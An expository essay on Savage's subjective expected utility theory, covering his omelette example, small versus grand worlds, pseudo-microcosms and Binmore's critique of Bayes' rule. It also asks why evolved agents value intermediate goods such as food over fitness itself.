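# Savage's small and large worlds, and why agents come to value intermediate goods rather than fitness

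## Acts, states, consequences and fitness

Subjective expected utility is a theory of choice under uncertainty. A person who follows it assigns a probability to each way the world might be, and a utility, a number for how much she wants it, to each thing that might happen to her. She then chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. The American statistician Leonard Savage gave the theory its standard form in 1954, and he took people's wants as given. Economists and biologists later asked where those wants come from. People want dinner, money and respect for their own sake, and often accept fewer descendants to get them. This is puzzling because natural selection favours whoever leaves more descendants, so one might expect it to have produced creatures that want descendants and treat everything else as a means.

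A woman who puts off having children until she has finished a degree and entered a profession gains income, better dinners and the regard of her colleagues, but she will probably have a smaller family. According to *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, investing in education and a career means people give up more to have children, delays births and lowers fertility. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* reports that a cohort of Chilean women past childbearing age had 2.7 children on average, and that the number fell as socioeconomic position rose. In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) cite the demographic transition, in which incomes rose and birth rates fell, as evidence that people readily give up expected offspring for other goods.

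That evidence is mixed. *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* notes that anthropologists have often found wealth and status to go with more children in small-scale and subsistence populations, while null and negative links appear especially in market economies. According to *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, many evolutionary demographers think that small modern families may be adaptive, since parents with fewer children can spend more on each. Even if they are right, only part of the puzzle is solved, because the woman still enjoys her dinner without thinking about what it does for her grandchildren. We still need to explain why, if she is rational, she values the dinner for itself rather than only as a means to offspring.

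### Savage's omelette

Studying how selection has shaped a person's wants requires a way to describe decisions that separates wants from beliefs. Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, second edition; first published 1954) does this with three terms. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. A consequence is "anything that may happen to the person". An act is a rule that assigns one consequence to every state, so two acts with the same consequence in every state count as the same act.

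Savage's example is an omelette. Someone has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and you have offered to finish making it. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, lies beside the bowl, and you must use it now or waste it. You can break it into the bowl with the others, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away unopened. The table lists Savage's consequences, each followed by an assumed utility in brackets.

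| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette (5) | No omelette, and five good eggs destroyed (−1) |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash (4) | Five-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash (3) |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, and one good egg destroyed (3) | Five-egg omelette (4) |

The utilities in the top two rows come from *Decision Theory, Lecture 1*, a set of teaching notes on the same example. The bottom row extends them by assuming that washing a saucer, losing an egg from the omelette and destroying a good egg each reduce utility by one unit. In the notes, the probability that the egg is good is 0.8. The expected utility is then 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 3.8 for the bowl, 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.8 for the saucer, and 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.2 for throwing the egg away, so the cook is indifferent between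 bowl and saucer. A cook with the same wants but a different belief about the egg should use the bowl if their confidence that it is good is above 0.8, use the saucer if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and throw the egg away if it is below 0.5.

The cook may not know what an act would lead to even when she knows the state. She may not know, for example, whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette. Savage handles this by enlarging the list of states. There are now four, because the egg is either good or rotten and one rotten egg either does or does not spoil the omelette. Each act again has a definite consequence in each state. He treats later choices in a similar way, by including them in the acts. "Break it into the bowl, and have toast if that goes wrong" is one act, and the same start followed by a trip to a restaurant is another. The lists grow quickly, and Savage confined practical use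 of the theory to what he called small worlds, simplified problems whose states, acts and consequences a person can list before choosing.

### One probability and one utility

The calculation above started with the numbers and derived the choice from them. Savage instead started with only a person's preferences between acts and asked what conditions those preferences must meet for such numbers to exist.

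Savage imposed seven conditions, called postulates. The person can rank any two acts, and the ranking does not run in circles. Her ranking of consequences does not depend on the state in which they arrive. If she would rather stake a prize on rain than on snow, she would do so whatever the prize. She is not indifferent to everything. The other three postulates are a version of the sure-thing principle, explained below, and two technical requirements. One of these is that she can divide the states into events as improbable as she likes, which is impossible if the number of states is finite. The two-state omelette problem therefore satisfies the postulates only if we imagine it alongside something like an endless series of coin tosses.

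From these conditions Savage proved what philosophers call a representation theorem. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, describe it as the culmination of his whole enterprise. If a person's preferences satisfy the postulates, there is exactly one probability measure P over the states, and essentially one utility function U over the consequences, such that she prefers act f to act g exactly when f has the higher expected utility. For an act with finitely many consequences, in a problem with finitely many relevant states, that quantity is

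EU(f) = the sum, over all states s, of P(s) × U(f(s)),

where f(s) is the consequence that act f yields in state s. "Essentially one" means that the zero and the unit of U are free, as with temperature scales: doubling all the utilities in the omelette table and adding ten would change no choice.

Both probabilities and utilities can be inferred from choices. To find out whether a person thinks a brown egg or a white one is more likely to be good, Savage would offer her a dollar for picking a good egg and see which she picks. Utilities are inferred from choices involving gambles. In the table, the utility of 4 for a six-egg omelette with a saucer to wash means that the cook is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble with a 5/6 chance of the clean six-egg omelette and a 1/6 chance of the ruined one, because 5/6 × 5 + 1/6 × (−1) = 4. She doesn't have to do this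 arithmetic, since the theorem shows only that she chooses as if she did.

Much of this framework depends on the sure-thing principle. Savage introduced it with the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and believes that the outcome of the next presidential election matters to the purchase. The businessman finds that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win. So he should buy without waiting for the result.

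The formal postulate does not mention knowledge. Suppose one picnic plan gives you ice cream if the day is dry and soup if it rains, and another gives you cake if the day is dry and soup if it rains. Since both plans give you soup if it rains, your choice should depend only on whether you prefer ice cream or cake, and it should stay the same if a sandwich replaces the soup in both plans. This condition allows the utilities of separate states to be added together.

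Richard Jeffrey, and later Judea Pearl, pointed out that the businessman's reasoning is sound only where the act does not change the probability of the event. A student might reason that revising is wasted effort whether she is going to pass the exam or fail it, and so decide not to revise, but revising changes her chance of passing. There is also evidence that people violate the principle even where it applies, as in the choice problems known as the Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes. That would not have troubled Savage much, because he thought his postulates a crude theory of how people behave and wanted them chiefly "to police my own decisions for consistency".

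The theorem allows U to assign value to any kind of consequence. Savage's list of possible consequences includes money, health, the approval of friends and the will of God. A person who cared only about how many grandchildren she had could satisfy every postulate, and so could a person who cared only about omelettes, so consistency cannot explain why far more people resemble the second than the first.

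### Fitness and the goods that lead to it

Fitness is expected reproductive success. As in expected utility, "expected" means an average over possible outcomes, so a healthy animal killed by lightning before it breeds was not necessarily less fit than its neighbours. Rayo and Robson measure fitness in offspring adjusted for quality, since a parent who bears eight children and loses seven has reproduced less successfully than one who bears three and raises them all. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* supports this adjustment. It uses church registers to follow three generations of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finns, and reports evidence of a trade-off between how many children a woman bore and how well those children survived and reproduced.

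An intermediate good matters to selection only through its effect on fitness. Food is the standard example. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) treats offspring as the final good and consumption as a means to them.

Rayo and Robson call a good primary if a person wants it for itself, and secondary if she wants it for what it brings. Food, which is intermediate for selection, is primary for the person eating it. The puzzle about the woman of twenty-five is why goods that are intermediate for selection are so often primary for the person who wants them. Money is Rayo and Robson's example of a secondary good. In the eighteenth century, Jeremy Bentham listed 26 kinds of simple pleasure and pain and counted wealth among the pleasures, but, as Rayo and Robson note, he justified including it by what money can buy.

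Schulz (2014) warns against equating fitness with utility, although both seem to measure how well a creature is doing. One reason is adaptive preferences, where people change their wants to suit their circumstances. For example, a man who talks himself out of wanting children may get everything he wants but leave no descendants.

### Utility as a summary and utility in the brain

So far utility has been a summary of choices. Savage insisted that, at least in principle, a person's choices between acts should settle what she prefers, rather than her reports of how she feels. On this reading, the saucer has higher utility because she chose it, so its utility can't explain her choice. Economists who follow the theory of revealed preference take the same view. Robson and Robalino call this representational utility and distinguish it from substantive utility, a quantity of neural activity that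 drives choice. More tentatively, they also propose hedonic utility, which adds that this activity is felt as pleasure.

Their main evidence for substantive utility is a 2014 experiment by Stauffer, Lak and Schultz. The experimenters offered two monkeys a choice between a fifty-fifty gamble over amounts of juice and a guaranteed amount, which they adjusted until the animal was indifferent. From many such choices they built a utility curve for each monkey, and the curve predicted other choices that they hadn't used to build it. They then gave the monkeys unexpected amounts of juice and recorded the firing of dopamine neurons. The firing rates varied with the amount of juice in much the same way as the utility curve.

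These experiments are good evidence that something in a primate's brain tracks utility, but weaker evidence that it drives choice. A signal could track the value of a reward without causing the choice, and neuroscientists still disagree about what dopamine does. Wolfram Schultz, one of the experimenters, stresses its role in learning, while Kent Berridge ties it to wanting and points to learning that happens without it. This matters for the evolutionary question because selection cannot act on utility if utility is only a summary of choices. If wants evolved, some heritable mechanism must produce them, though it need not be a single quantity or involve dopamine.

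### Three things that "learning a preference" can mean

Selection can establish a taste over generations. If some foragers inherit a stronger liking for fat than others, and fat keeps them alive through lean seasons, they leave more children and the liking spreads without any forager learning anything. A person can also acquire a taste within her own life, as when someone who disliked coffee at fifteen drinks it for pleasure at thirty. Or her tastes may stay the same while she learns how to get what she already wants, for example by finding out which hillside has ripe berries in August.

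Savage's two functions help to distinguish these. Selection on tastes alters U across generations, and acquiring a taste alters it within a lifetime. Learning about the hillside alters P. An observer who saw only that the forager had begun to climb the hill each August could not tell whether U or P had changed.

The line can be hard to draw in practice, as with money. People respond to money so automatically that it might seem to be an acquired taste, and researchers once thought brain imaging could not distinguish this response from the response to sex. A 2010 study by Sescousse and colleagues found subtle differences, which Rayo and Robson take to reflect money's role as a means.

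Most evolutionary models of utility combine selection on tastes with learning about means, because the two processes draw on different information. Many generations of ancestors did well by eating fat, and an inherited liking for it can pass that experience on, but only the hunter can find out where the deer are this morning. This difference does not explain why people inherit a liking for fat rather than a desire for children and the intelligence to work out that eating fat helps. Arthur Robson argues, using a 2001 model, that people have too few children in one lifetime to learn from. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, argue instead that selection cannot give anyone a good enough prior understanding of how the world works.

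## What Savage meant by a small world

Savage's omelette table covers only breakfast, although the cook's choice may have later effects. Savage counted later choices as part of an act, so it is not obvious how far into the future an act should extend. If it included every later choice, a person would make a single decision about how to live the rest of her life in every circumstance that might arise. Savage called the world of this fully detailed decision the grand world. A small world is a less detailed version of it, with few enough states and acts for someone to think through.

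### Two proverbs

Savage explained the difference with two proverbs. "Look before you leap" stands for choosing a complete plan in advance, and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" stands for leaving later choices until they arise. He thought people should plan ahead as long as doing so doesn't take too much time or other resources, but that there are countless choices they can't practically consider unless those choices arise.

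Looking ahead soon means comparing too many plans. Suppose a woman planning a picnic faces ten yes-or-no uncertainties, such as whether it will rain and whether her brother will bring his children. Together these make 2^10, or 1,024, states. If she will know the state by the time she acts, and could do any of three things in each, she has 3^1,024 complete plans to compare, a number with 489 digits. Savage thought nobody could plan a picnic or play chess by the proverb "Look before you leap", even after reducing the states and acts as far as is reasonable.

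People often cite this passage for the phrases "utterly ridiculous" and "preposterous". Savage called it "utterly ridiculous" to imagine every possible policy for the rest of one's life, in minute detail, and settle on one now, because no human being could come close to doing it. He called the first proverb "preposterous" only "if carried to extremes", and in the same sentence he argued that it was nonetheless "the proper subject of our further discussion". A person who crosses bridges as she comes to them, he explained, is still looking before she leaps, but in a world that she has deliberately made small. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, instead takes both phrases to be Savage's verdict on using the theory outside small worlds.

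Binmore is nearly right about practice. Savage said that any claim his book had to realism depended on the separate decisions people actually face, and on some of them working like the grand decision in miniature. But he did not say that his postulates fail in the grand world. He wrote that the idea of a single lifelong decision had guided his whole argument in principle, and he used the grand world, "tongue in cheek", as the standard for judging small ones. So while Binmore gives the theory no authority in the grand world, on Savage's own account it holds most strictly there, although nobody can do the calculation.

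A second difference is that Binmore counts any game as a small world "almost by definition", whereas Savage chose chess as an example of something too complicated to plan. Binmore seems to require only that a complete list of possibilities exists in principle, as it does for chess because the rules fix every possible position. Savage seems to require that a person could examine the whole list, which no chess player could do. *Making decisions in large worlds* uses this stricter test, and calls a world small if it is feasible always to look before you leap. Noughts and crosses is simple enough for a human player to do this.

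### Grouping states together

Savage compared smaller and larger worlds before he wrote of small and grand ones. A world of a dozen eggs, each either good or rotten, has 2^12, or 4,096, states. If only the one brown egg matters, there are two states. "The brown egg is rotten" describes the smaller world completely, but it covers 2,048 states of the larger world, one for each possible condition of the other eleven eggs. A small-world state is therefore a set of grand-world states.

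Making a world smaller in this sense means ignoring distinctions between possibilities without leaving any possibility out. The cook who thinks only about the brown egg has not assumed that the other eggs are good. Savage also allowed people to drop states they consider virtually impossible, but he treated this as a separate kind of simplification.

He also thought that using the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle, but he objected to using the largest possible world, the entire history of the universe, for every problem. His main objection was that this description is vague, and he suspected that nobody could make it precise without leaving something out. Smaller worlds are also easier to work with.

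### Consequences that are really gambles

A small world simplifies consequences as well as states. In the omelette problem, how good a six-egg omelette is depends on what happens next, even though the omelette seems to be a definite result. Savage's other example is a man called Jones, who can buy a sedan or a convertible for a thousand dollars, or keep the money. The simplest analysis treats these as three certain enjoyments, but the value of each depends on later events. The convertible is more fragile than the sedan and worth having only if Jones manages to arrange a long holiday somewhere warm and scenic. If someone in his family falls ill, he will wish he had kept the money, and if prices rise sharply, he will be glad he spent it. Savage concluded that what people treat as a sure consequence is usually an act whose consequences are uncertain.

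He built this into the definition of a small world. He starts from the grand world, where the person has a probability P over the states and has already expressed every consequence as a utility. A grand-world act assigns a utility to each state, and she ranks these acts by their average utility under P. She sorts the grand-world states into groups, and each group becomes a small-world state. She also picks a finite list of grand-world acts, such as owning the convertible, to serve as small-world consequences. A small-world act assigns one of these consequences to each small-world state, much as a lottery ticket assigns an outcome to each possible draw. In Savage's lottery, the possible outcomes are winning a car, winning a goat, facing a firing squad and carrying on as before.

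To find what a small-world act is worth in a particular grand-world state, she looks up the group to which the state belongs, sees which prize the act assigns to that group, and takes the value of that prize in that grand-world state. Averaging over all the grand-world states gives

E(act) = the sum, over all prizes k, of P(the act yields k) × E(k, given that the act yields k).

She prefers one small-world act to another exactly when this number is higher.

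To illustrate with invented figures, suppose Jones thinks there is a 10% chance of serious illness in his family. The thousand dollars would have a utility of 20 for him if illness strikes and 5 if it does not, while the convertible would have a utility of 2 or 8. The expected utility of the cash is then 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5 and that of the convertible is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.4, so he buys the car. If he comes to think that the chance of illness is 30%, the cash has an expected utility of 9.5 and the convertible 6.2, so he keeps his money. An observer whose small world contained only the car and the cash would say that Jones's tastes had changed, when only his estimate of the risk of illness had. The utility of a small-world consequence therefore depends partly on the agent's beliefs.

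Savage also noted that winning money lets a person choose among purchases she could not otherwise afford, so a cash prize is more accurately a set of acts than a single act. He proposed representing the set by its best member, which seemed enough for a first attempt.

In a small world whose consequences are meals, the utility of a meal is an average over everything that eating it may lead to, including pleasure, a good night's sleep, an upset stomach and perhaps more surviving children. Even a woman who cared only about children would assign utilities to meals, and she might choose the same meals as someone who loves food. So her choices in a small world cannot by themselves show whether food is a primary good for her, wanted for itself, or a secondary one, wanted for its effects. To find out, we would have to change what she believes about the effects of food and see whether she still wanted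 it.

The construction also assumes that she already has the grand-world probabilities needed to calculate the average. It shows how a meal can stand in for its effects, but not how anyone could know what those effects are.

### Microcosms and pseudo-microcosms

A small world can mislead the person who uses it. Savage called a small world a pseudo-microcosm if the person's choices among its acts satisfy his seven postulates, even if it doesn't match the grand world. He called it a microcosm if, in addition, the probabilities those choices imply match her grand-world probabilities for the same events, and the utility of each small-world consequence is its average utility in the grand world.

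Three of the postulates, including the sure-thing principle, hold automatically in any small world built this way. The others need checking. For example, Jones must rank the prizes in the same order whichever small-world event occurs, and if he would rather stake one prize on a holiday than on no holiday, he must feel the same about every other prize. Savage was optimistic that people could turn any small world into a pseudo-microcosm by enlarging it somewhat.

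He then proved, to his own surprise, that the utilities always match. In every pseudo-microcosm, average utility in the grand world works as the utility function. The probabilities need not match. If a person prefers prize h to prize g, her choices imply that an event B has the probability

Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g, given B) / E(h − g).

The last term, E(h − g), is how much better h is than g on average, and E(h − g, given B) is how much better h is on average when B occurs. If h's advantage is larger than average when B occurs, her choices make B look more probable than she thinks it is.

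Savage's example is a square with sides one unit long. Each point in the square is a grand-world state, and the probability of a region is its area. Each vertical line is a small-world state, so the small-world description gives how far to the right the true point lies but not how high. The possible consequences are getting nothing or getting one of a few multiples of a single prize, whose value is always positive but varies from point to point. Savage left that value general. If the prize is worth 1 everywhere in the left half of the square and 3 everywhere in the right half, its average value is 2. The right half has probability 1/2, but by the formula the person's choices would then imply a probability of 1/2 × 3/2 = 3/4.

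The same figures fit Jones. Suppose he thinks he has a 50% chance of getting his holiday. The convertible is worth 3 to him if he gets the holiday and 1 if he doesn't, and having no car is worth 0. Someone offers him one of two free tickets. The first wins the convertible if he gets the holiday, and the second wins it if he doesn't. The table shows three ways to value each ticket.

| Ticket | His own probability and the car's actual value | Implied probability and average value | His own probability and average value |
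|---|---|---|---|
| Convertible if he gets the holiday | 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 | 3/4 × 2 = 1.5 | 1/2 × 2 = 1 |
| Convertible if he does not | 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 | 1/4 × 2 = 0.5 | 1/2 × 2 = 1 |

The first two methods give the same result, so a pseudo-microcosm does not make Jones choose badly. But it misleads anyone who takes 3/4 to be his opinion about the holiday. It also misleads an adviser who asks him how likely the holiday is, multiplies the answer by the average value of a convertible, and tells him that the tickets are equally good.

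No choice among these prizes would expose the mistake, because in Savage's example the value of every prize rises and falls in the same proportion. If we add a sedan that is worth 1.5 with or without the holiday, Jones would still rather stake the convertible on the holiday, but he would not care which event he staked the sedan on. This violates one of the postulates, which is a sign that something is wrong with the small world.

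A pseudo-microcosm is a microcosm when E(h − g, given B) equals E(h − g) for every pair of prizes h and g and every small-world event B with positive probability. Learning which event has occurred must not change how much better one prize is expected to be than another. If the postulates hold, checking one pair of prizes that differ in average value is enough. Two such prizes would pass at once if each had the same value in every grand-world state. Savage admitted, after a conversation with Francesco Brambilla, that even this takes the grand world rather seriously, since someone would have to know that nothing in it could change what those prizes are worth.

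Such prizes are hard to find for another reason. Savage's proof requires that, for every consequence, some act yields that consequence in every state. Gaifman and Liu object that a traveller cannot arrive by plane in a state where the airline has cancelled the flight. A coarse description of the prize avoids this difficulty, since Jones can own a convertible whether or not he goes on holiday, but then its value depends on the holiday. If we describe the prize more finely, as driving a convertible on a holiday in the sun, its value may be steadier, but no act can yield it in a state where there is no holiday. Gaifman and Liu prove a version of the theorem that needs only two acts that each yield a single consequence in every state, provided that the two differ in value and that we consider only acts with finitely many consequences. This greatly reduces the difficulty but doesn't remove it.

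### Choosing a small world without a rule

Savage wrote that he could not formulate criteria for choosing a small world. He believed the choice might be a matter of judgement and experience, for which no complete and sharply defined principles exist. He took some comfort that everyone has practice at making this choice and that people largely agree on it. He also thought it unlikely that anyone would mistake a pseudo-microcosm for a real microcosm. But he called his failure to find a usable test "ground for caution".

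His confidence has some support. When there are several different prizes, their values will seldom vary in exactly the same proportion, so a mismatch will usually show up as a violation of the postulates. But it won't show up this way when there are only two consequences. If Jones can win only the convertible or nothing, there is no second prize to reveal the inconsistency. A pseudo-microcosm is therefore hardest to detect in the simplest problems, such as getting a car or not, or eating or not.

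Savage felt sure about the case of a lottery with numbered tickets drawn from a drum. The numbers affect an ordinary person's life only through the rules of the lottery, so they cannot change what a car or a thousand dollars is worth. He noted an exception for someone who holds other tickets, or who has dealings with someone who does. Few uncertainties that matter to people are so isolated. A drought, for example, may determine both who has food and how much a meal is worth.

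Shafer (1986) makes a more general criticism in *Savage Revisited*. He argues that people construct the small worlds in which they judge probabilities and utilities. On this view, someone who analyses a decision by expected utility is arguing that it resembles a gambler's decision in a pure game of chance, and the resemblance may or may not be convincing. Savage's own discussion supports this criticism somewhat, since the only small world he could confidently call a microcosm was a game of chance.

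### Whether a ranking survives more detail

Nobody can describe the grand world, so comparing a small world with it is impractical. It is easier to add some detail to the small world and see whether the ranking of the acts changes. The demand that a ranking should survive this kind of refinement comes mainly from the philosopher James Joyce. According to *Interventionist decision theory* (Stern, 2017), Joyce objected that David Lewis's version of causal decision theory, in which people judge acts by what the acts would cause, does not apply to the small-world decisions people face in real life. People never have a complete description of their situation, so a theory that gives the right answer only with a complete description cannot help them.

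Expected utility can meet the demand. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, cite Joyce (1999, 2000) for the point that grouping outcomes makes no difference if the utility of each coarse outcome is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the finer outcomes within it. Suppose a gamble has equal chances of yielding utilities of 0, 1 and 2, so its expected utility is 1. If we merge the two lower outcomes, the merged outcome has a utility of 1/2 and a probability of 2/3, and the gamble's expected utility is still 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2 = 1.

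Not every theory of choice has this property. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility lets a cautious person give extra weight to bad outcomes. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the function squares the probability, the same gamble is worth 0 + (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1 = 5/9. The two lower outcomes, taken as a gamble of their own, are worth (1/2)² = 1/4. Replacing them with that value gives 1/4 + (1/3)² × (2 − 1/4) = 4/9. Merging the two outcomes lowers the gamble's value, so Buchak restricts her theory to fully described outcomes.

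Thoma and Weisberg show that adding detail can reverse a ranking. Many people would rather have a million dollars for certain than a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. If the utilities of nothing, one million and five million are 0, 1 and 2, Buchak's theory gives the same ranking, with a value of 1 for the certain million and 0.9901 for the gamble. But a millionaire can still fall ill or lose a lawsuit, so the "certain" million is itself a gamble. When Thoma and Weisberg replaced each prize with a bell curve of ways life might turn out, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the million was worth about 0.887 and the gamble about 0.900. A narrower curve could restore the original ranking, but they think it would assume an implausible degree of confidence about the future.

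Expected utility avoids such reversals only if it uses the right averages. Suppose one ticket wins Jones the convertible if he gets no holiday, and another wins him the sedan in the same event. If he uses the convertible's overall average of 2, the first ticket is worth 1/2 × 2 = 1 and the second 1/2 × 1.5 = 0.75, so he chooses the first. But a convertible is worth only 1 without a holiday, so the first ticket is worth 1/2 × 1 = 0.5, and he should choose the second. He could avoid the mistake by giving the convertible different utilities with and without the holiday, but that would mean giving up Savage's assumption that a consequence has the same utility in every state.

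A small world can pass this test once and fail it when more detail is added. Jones might add the holiday to his description and find that his ranking stays the same, then add the risk of illness and find that it changes. Only the grand world contains every relevant detail, so he can become more confident in his small world but never certain of it.

### Detail, foresight and time

Savage's small worlds differ from the grand world in how much detail they contain and how much a person must foresee. Time has no formal role in his theory. He would include the date in the event itself and say that "Lincoln's assassination in 1865" obtains, meaning that it is part of the true description of the world. Decisions are also timeless, because a single plan covers every later choice.

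Later readers have put more weight on how the list of states can change. Binmore's example of a large world is science, where people cannot even guess which lists of states they will think reasonable in the future. Ignoring too many known distinctions is a different problem and easier to fix. Jones can divide "I own a convertible" into cases with and without a holiday whenever he likes, because he already knows what a holiday is, but he cannot divide it by a distinction that nobody has thought of yet.

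## What makes a world too large for expected utility

A world can be too large for expected utility because it has more states than a person can examine, because nobody has thought of some of its states, or because its regularities change while the person is learning them. The picnic planner faces the first problem, since the number of plans to compare has 489 digits. Jones faces the second, since nobody can plan around a distinction that has never been drawn. Better methods of calculation might help the planner but would not help Jones.

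### Long lists, missing states and shifting regularities

A shuffled pack of cards can be in any of about 8 × 10^67 orders. Nobody could examine them one by one, but anyone who knows what a pack contains can describe them all and work out that the top card has a 1 in 13 chance of being an ace. A large number of states causes little difficulty when the states are alike in the ways that matter to the decision, but it is a problem in chess, where two positions that differ by one pawn may require quite different moves.

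Binmore remarks that nobody would blame Isaac Newton for failing to consider that speeds close to that of light do not simply add up, or that a particle of light might be in two places at once. Newton could have described the position and speed of every planet in ever finer detail without coming across either idea. An unforeseen possibility may lie outside every state on a person's list or be hidden inside one, as when a cook who has never heard of salmonella counts an infected egg as good. Going through the list more carefully will not reveal it in either case.

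Regularities can also change. Suppose a forager picks berries on one of two hillsides, and each year there is a 10% chance that the better hillside becomes the worse one. At the end of every season she finds out which was better. Over many years each hillside is better about half the time, so if she assumes that the odds never change and counts how often each hillside was better, she will conclude that each has about a 50% chance of being better this year. If she knows about the switching, she will go back to last year's better hillside and be right 90% of the time.

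She can fit the switching into Savage's framework by treating each state as a whole history. Over ten years, there are 1,024 possible histories of which hillside was better, and she can calculate the probability of each from the 10% rule and a probability for the first year. If she does not know how often the hillsides switch, she can include a range of possible rates among the states and learn which fits. A known law of change makes the list of states longer but leaves nothing out. But she cannot list a kind of change she has never considered, such as the arrival of a new blight, so she is then missing a state, as Newton was.

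*Rationality, decisions and large worlds* (Drechsler, 2012) uses different categories. Under state space uncertainty, a person's list of states is incomplete. Under option uncertainty, she cannot say what an act would lead to in every state. Under ambiguity, she cannot settle on a single set of probabilities. Savage handled option uncertainty by adding states, as in the omelette example, so this kind of uncertainty may only make the list of states longer. Ambiguity is harder to treat as a matter of size, because it can arise with only two states.

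### Binmore's argument about Bayes' rule

Under Bayes' rule, a person who learns that F has happened changes her probability for E to P(E and F) / P(F). Her probabilities before the news are her prior, and those after it are her posterior. Many economists believe that rational learning is just the application of this rule. Binmore thinks Savage's theory supports the rule only in small worlds.

He argues that Savage's postulates require only that a person's choices be consistent with one another. Consistency is worth having only after she has imagined what she would believe under every possible future and revised those beliefs until they fit together, which she can do only in a small world. Bayes' rule then merely records conclusions she has already reached. In a larger world, where she can't finish that work, the rule lacks even that justification.

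Binmore is right that the axioms require only consistency. In his example, a roulette player feels lucky and bets accordingly. If her bets are consistent with one another, they reveal probabilities that satisfy every axiom, even if those probabilities are far from the frequencies with which the ball lands in each pocket.

It is less obvious when consistency is worth having. Binmore points out that physicists use both quantum theory and relativity, which contradict each other where they overlap, because each predicts accurately in its own domain. On his reading, Savage valued consistency mainly as a test of gut feelings. Suppose a smallholder thinks there is a 30% chance that her well will run dry this summer and a 50% chance of a dry spring. When she considers each kind of spring separately, her gut feeling is that the well has an 80% chance of running dry after a dry one and a 10% chance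 after a wet one. These estimates are inconsistent with her original 30%, because 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45%.

She could raise today's estimate to 45%, lower the estimate she imagines making after a dry spring to 50%, or lower her probability of a dry spring. If she trusts the imagined estimate most, because she has lived through several dry springs, she will raise today's estimate to 45%. When a dry spring then comes, Bayes' rule gives 0.40 / 0.50 = 80%, the same estimate she had imagined. This is why Binmore calls the rule "a mere book-keeping tool". She has worked out her prior from her imagined posteriors, whereas textbooks start with the prior.

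Limited evidence suggests that Savage saw it this way. When he met the French economist Maurice Allais in Paris, he gave inconsistent answers to Allais's choice problem and revised them once someone pointed this out. He therefore treated inconsistency as a reason to think again. But correcting one set of answers is much less than surveying every possible future, and Binmore presents the fuller procedure as his own reading of Savage.

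People also have a reason to be consistent that does not depend on this exercise. Suppose the smallholder keeps her original numbers, and a neighbour offers her a series of trades. She sells him a ticket for $31 that pays $100 if the well runs dry. She then bets him $35 at even odds that the spring will be dry. After the spring she buys the ticket back, for $79 if it was dry or $9 if it was wet. Each trade looks good or fair to her when she makes it, but she loses $13 in total whether the spring is dry or wet.

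Binmore replies that arguments of this type assume a person who must take one side or the other of any bet, and he doubts that any financier has ever felt bound to do so. The smallholder could refuse to trade. The threat of a sure loss also gives her a reason only to keep her beliefs consistent, not to think they are accurate. She would be equally safe from the neighbour with 45% today and 80% after a dry spring, or with 30% today and 50% after a dry spring.

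Binmore himself makes an exception for statisticians who choose a prior because similar priors have worked well in similar problems. He describes their use of history as an imperfect substitute for imagining every future. A prior can therefore be trusted because of its record, even if nobody has examined all its implications. This weakens the second step of his argument, but only where the new problem resembles the old ones.

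In a world that is merely complicated, she might take short cuts instead of examining every future. To describe her beliefs about the picnic's 1,024 states, she would in general need 1,023 probabilities. If she judges the ten uncertainties to be independent of one another, she needs only ten. But that judgement may be wrong for the very combinations she has not thought about. Short cuts do not help where states are missing, because she cannot imagine how she would react to news she has no way to describe.

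Binmore also argues that a person with limited time should sometimes break Bayes' rule. She will sensibly think hardest about the futures she finds likely. Suppose a bank manager has thought little about a credit crunch but vaguely considers "a crunch, and the government rescues us" more likely than "a crunch, and we fail". When the crunch of 2007 arrives, she studies the matter properly and concludes that failure is more likely. If she has learned only that there is a crunch, Bayes' rule does not allow this reversal. It divides both probabilities by the probability of a crunch, so rescue must remain more likely.

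Defenders of Bayes' rule could say that she has learned both that the crunch has come and what her own analysis shows. That is a fair description, but she would have needed prior probabilities for the results of analyses she had not yet done. Her list of states would have to cover her own future reasoning as well as the economy. The case shows that the rule can be difficult to apply even when every state is familiar.

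The rule may still be right where Savage's justification for it fails. Binmore gives a separate justification based on long-run frequencies. For example, a player wins if a die shows three or less, and she learns that the result is odd. If she crosses out the even numbers in a long record of rolls, about a third of the remaining rolls will be ones, a third threes and a third fives, so her chance of winning is 2/3. This reasoning needs only stable frequencies, and it works for a shuffled pack of cards despite the enormous number of possible orders.

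Bayesians also argue that the choice of prior matters less as evidence accumulates. Theorems guarantee that posteriors approach the true probabilities, but Binmore notes that they assume fixed true probabilities exist. The versions he has in mind also require a finite list of states, each with a positive prior probability. The first assumption fails for the forager, who wrongly expects fixed odds on her hillsides. Newton could not have met the last requirement, because he could not give a positive probability to a theory he had never thought of.

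### Approximating the grand world

Defenders of expected utility often treat the grand world as an ideal that a person can approach by adding whatever detail seems to matter, much as an engineer who first ignores friction can add it later. Savage's use of the grand world as a standard for small ones fits this view. But *Making decisions in large worlds* interprets the second half of his book as an attempt, usually considered a failure by those who know of it, to develop quite different ideas for large worlds.

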